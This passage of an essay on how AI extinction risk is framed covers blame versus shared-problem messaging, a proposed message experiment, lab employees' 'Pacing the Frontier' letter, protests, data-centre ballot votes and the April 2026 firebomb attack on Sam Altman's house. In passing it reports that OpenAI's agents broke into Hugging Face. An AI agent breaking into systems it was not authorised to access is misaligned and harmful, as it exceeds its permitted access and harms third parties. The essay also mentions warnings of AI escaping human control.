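| Group blame | AI companies are knowingly risking everyone's lives to beat their rivals |
| Shared problem | Companies and governments are trapped in a race that none can safely leave alone, and everyone could lose |
| Both | Companies are responsible for the danger, but their employees would die too and have the same reason to want an agreement |
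| Facts only | The same facts about the danger, with no account of who or what is to blame |
| Control | A text of the same length about something else |

The first four texts should give the same facts, name the same speaker and end with the same description of what people can do. Otherwise one message might prompt more action just because it offered more hope, since believing that action can work predicts action about as well as a sense of injustice does. Researchers should also write several versions of each message, so that one unusually good or bad text doesn't decide the result.

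Researchers should measure protest and cooperation separately, because a message could increase one and reduce the other. For protest, they could count how many people send a prepared email to their representative or give part of a bonus to a group that campaigns against AI companies. For cooperation, they could offer participants the chance to donate to an organisation that helps rival companies and governments agree on safety rules, or have them play a collective-risk game with partners they know work in AI. They should also report the share of participants who do none of these things, because the average alone could make a message look successful when it made a few people very active but persuaded many others that the problem was somebody else's.

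If 10% of people sent the email after one message and 13% after another, researchers would need about 1,800 people per group, or 9,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is expensive but realistic, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their experiments on AI headlines. Researchers should contact participants again after one month and after six, and ask what they have done since. Effects on behaviour will probably have shrunk by then. If the difference had fallen from 3 points to 1.2, detecting it would take more than 10,000 people per group, so the later surveys would be more useful for measuring anger, efficacy and willingness to cooperate.

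A sample of the public would answer only half of the question, because the common-identity model also makes a prediction about the people who would otherwise be blamed. Researchers should run a smaller version with people who work at AI companies, asking them to sign a real statement in support of a verified slowdown. With about 350 people reading each message, they could usually detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who sign. If blame led more of the public to act but made these employees less likely to sign, campaigners would have to decide whose help they needed more.

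## Who gets blamed for AI risk, and what have people done about it?

Campaigners, politicians and executives have publicly described AI risk both as the fault of a particular group and as a shared problem. Some blamed AI companies and the people who work for them, while company staff mostly described a race that nobody could safely leave on their own. During the same period, people signed letters, protested and voted, and somebody threw a firebomb at a chief executive's house. The two kinds of message overlapped in time and reached many of the same people, so we can't use these events to separate their effects.

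In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and only 3% had a lot. People can distrust executives over jobs or privacy without holding them responsible for a risk of extinction. But this distrust makes most listeners receptive to a speaker who accuses these executives, an advantage that an executive asking to be trusted with a solution lacks.

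### Messages that name a culprit

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made the harshest appeal in a comment on Nate Soares's post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wanted people to shame and ostracise those who lead, fund or work for companies trying to build superintelligence, and later to offer them redemption if they left and exposed what they had seen. Soares had urged people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", without acting as if the belief were shameful. Miller thought candour about the technology wasn't enough, because people pass moral judgement on other people, not on runaway competition or unfortunate outcomes in game theory. He also argued that a parent denounces anyone who threatens her children, so campaigners who won't denounce AI developers look as if they don't believe their own warnings.

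In other comments, posted as geoffreymiller, he argues that elections and treaties are too slow, while stigma could strip the work of its prestige almost at once. He adds that "stigmatization isn't violence". His earlier essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* similarly predicts that regulation might delay AI research slightly, but a moral taboo could delay it much more.

One reply to the plea came from an alignment researcher at OpenAI who took the risk seriously and had preordered Soares's book. The researcher wrote that the tactic was aimed at people like them and probably wouldn't work. Commenters had brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and the researcher didn't want to talk to anyone who made such comparisons. Critics of blame expect this kind of defensive reaction, but this is only one person's. Somebody who felt ashamed and quietly turned down a job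 at an AI company would have had little reason to say so in the thread.

Another commenter suggested calling the work evil rather than the worker. The commenter argued that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually, as many employees would have to do before resigning or objecting.

Politicians have mostly blamed leaders in tech and government. On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders said tech leaders were making decisions about AI for profit. He also blamed Congress under both parties, and called President Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". Bannon said of the tech leaders that "their arrogance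 is overwhelming".

For Sanders, this continued an older campaign against oligarchy. He names Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in his remarks on AI just as he did in his earlier speeches, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*. In a September statement from his Senate office, he refused to leave humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Voters who already agree with him about billionaires can accept this message without learning anything about alignment, so their applause is weak evidence of whether they fear extinction.

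Sanders and Bannon shared a stage because they both opposed the AI companies, but they disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove Chinese nationals from American labs. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders was also preparing a bill, but Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action."

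The event also mixed two frames, an appeal to shared humanity and an attack on tech leaders. On their web page, the organisers wrote of "centering our common humanity" and of trust and collaborative problem-solving. Sanders himself compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, an image in which everyone in the car is in danger. Attendees heard both frames on the same day, so even a careful survey at the door couldn't have separated their effects.

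### Messages about a race nobody can leave alone

The clearest message that AI risk is a shared problem came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself, according to the text reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't accuse anyone or ask any company to slow down yet.

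Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for one of them.

| This lab's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

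A lab scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both labs race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down won't solve it unless somebody enforces it, because each lab gains by breaking the promise.

In these scores, winning the race is the best outcome. A lab that thinks a rushed superintelligence could kill its own staff should rate winning lower. If the 4 becomes a 2, racing is still better when the rival races (1 against 0), but slowing down is now better when the rival slows down (3 against 2). Each lab then wants to slow down if it can trust the other to do so, and inspections might create enough trust. So executives who say they are trapped but also warn that AI could kill everyone need to explain why they can't at least agree to inspect each other. Experts quoted in Nolan's (2026)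 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* say that companies want a neutral, government-backed system that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow improvements in AI when safeguards can't keep pace, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were much weaker. On 30 November he set out principles for legislation, including independent tests and government power to block models that fail them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks depend heavily on choices made by "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it". That makes his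 own company partly responsible, but it spreads the responsibility so widely that readers may not know whom to pressure.

A race can also be an argument for going faster. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for a similar reason, saying America would "lose the race to China". Both describe a competition that no one can leave safely, but Amodei concludes that Congress should impose limits, while Johnson concludes that it shouldn't rush to do so. The conclusion a speaker draws depends largely on whether they present China as another party caught in the race or as an opponent that must not win it.

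Jacob Coxon combined the two frames when he resigned from Anthropic, in effect holding the companies responsible and using the race to explain their behaviour. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, though his main worry about Anthropic was what competition might push it to do. His message was the most widely seen of all those described here, but because it used both frames, its reach is poor evidence for the appeal of either one on its own.

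### What people did

#### Employees and their companies

"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later gave the number as 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The signatories worked for companies that are normally bitter rivals, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that their agreement was "striking".

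The wording presumably helped, since so many employees probably wouldn't have signed a statement that called them reckless. But the request was also modest. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said many signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, so a statement that blamed nobody but demanded an immediate halt might have attracted far fewer signatures.

The companies went further in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day Amodei published his essay. Supporters of shared-problem language could call this their best result, while supporters of blame could point out that it came four days after Coxon publicly accused two of the companies. Both could be right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already spoken in July of discussing the need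 to slow down, and Coxon's accusation may have made it harder to wait.

A slowdown is much easier to endorse than to carry out. The firmest step so far came in November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

#### Protests, emails and votes

Public protests about extinction have been small. In March 2026, campaigners held a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Soares spoke there, as did Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI. Protests like this ask chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else does too, a demand Transformer describes as hedged. The demand treats the risk as a shared problem, while protesting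 outside a company's office suggests that the company is to blame. Either could explain the low turnout, as could the difficulty of rallying people around extinction.

Some campaigners preferred to contact politicians. After "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, one supporter posted an email for Americans to copy and send to their representatives. The supporter told them not to worry much about framing or policy details, because a staff member would probably just add one to a tally of people who want AI regulated. If offices do handle such emails that way, framing matters only for getting people to write. There appears to be no public count of how many people sent the email.

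Far more people took action over data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about them, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

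These votes fit the idea that people act when they can name whoever is responsible, but other explanations fit just as well. The harm was local and familiar. Voting on a ballot measure also takes little effort for people who may be voting anyway, and a win can block a particular building, whereas no town election offers a vote against superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders and Bannon had both joined the opposition to data centres before they shared a stage, but a resident who votes to protect her water supply may have no opinion about extinction.

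### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer wrote later that month that officers had reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years and written online about existential risk from AI. These allegations were made within weeks of the arrest, before any trial, so they don't establish what he did or why. Within two days police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued.

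PauseAI condemned the attack and all intimidation and harassment, and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Some social media users cheered the attacker on, but a handful of posts can't show how common that reaction was.

Safety groups had dealt with violent language before. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as director of public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

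The attack is weak evidence that blaming people for AI risk leads to violence. Even if the allegations are true, they mostly concern a belief that AI could kill everyone, which is part of the message whether campaigners blame a group or describe AI risk as a shared problem. Someone who has decided on violence will find a target even if no campaigner supplies one. A great many people have also heard executives blamed for AI risk and have not attacked anybody. To show that blame makes violence more likely, researchers would have to compare the rates of violence among people who had heard different messages.

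One attack isn't enough to estimate even a single rate. If such attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, seeing one in a given period is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. A difference between two frames would have to be enormous to show up in data like these.

Transformer suggests that political organising may even reduce the danger of violence by giving angry people something else to do. It points out that decades of climate campaigning haven't led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. The two movements differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the matter. But campaigners can decide without proof not to publish home addresses or describe employees as less than human, since neither seems necessary for holding a company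 responsible.

### Does blame divide people, or does leaving it out excuse the companies?

People who oppose blame mainly worry that AI companies will cooperate less with people who call them evil, and that blame could turn AI safety into one party's cause, as happened to some extent with climate change. The OpenAI researcher who replied to Miller also cited climate change, as a case in which radicals often hurt their own cause. Sanders's speech shows how AI safety could become partisan too, because a listener who likes Trump heard an attack on him along with the warning about superintelligence.

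Blaming companies seems to have different effects from blaming politicians. Distrust of AI leaders, at 74%, is too widespread to be confined to one party, and Bannon attacked them as fiercely as Sanders did. Leiserowitz explained Americans' falling belief in global warming by what Republican leaders said, not by how harshly campaigners spoke about oil companies. Avoiding blame hasn't kept Trump's support either. He called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax" on 14 September, right after the companies' own cooperative appeals for a slowdown.

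Miller wants to keep AI safety from becoming a left-wing or right-wing cause, and recommends giving each audience arguments that suit its values. This is hard to do, as his own remarks at a conference of national conservatives show. There he described the AI industry as largely secular, liberal and globalist. This may have persuaded his audience, but liberals who saw the clip could easily have concluded that the campaign was against them.

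Those who favour blame think that talk of a race excuses the people running it too easily, because a company under pressure from the race can also help cause it. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which it sets an example of responsible behaviour and other companies have to match it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the company also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by building ever more powerful models. When Amodei published his principles for legislation, Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Sanders on a ban, replied that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

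Defenders of the cooperative approach can reply that Amodei was asking for laws that would bind his own company. They can also point to the more than a thousand employees who signed a public request, many more people than came to the March protest. If a few thousand people at a few companies control how fast AI develops, persuading them could matter more than drawing a large crowd to a protest. But the employees asked the federal government to act, and it has so far done little. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". An agreement among insiders may still need voters' support before Congress will turn it into law.

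#### Would a mass movement still be about extinction?

Even people who want voters involved disagree about what to campaign on. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. He blames the problems in all these areas on a small group of investors and executives with too much power and no guardrails. On this view, people who disagree about superintelligence can campaign together because they want to restrain the same companies. Sherman, who now runs his own campaign groups, thinks the public mainly needs persuading "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad.

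The AI policy commentator Anton Leicht is sceptical of a popular movement for AI safety. He thinks the field's greatest strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also fears that a campaign covering every concern about AI would end up dropping extinction, because the demands that draw a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that organise will decide what the laws contain.

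Events in Washington on the day of the Assembly gave Leicht some support. While Sanders was warning about AI escaping human control, the House was preparing to vote, possibly that same day, on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield Americans from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. Politicians had noticed that voters were angry about AI, and this bill was the quickest response they found.
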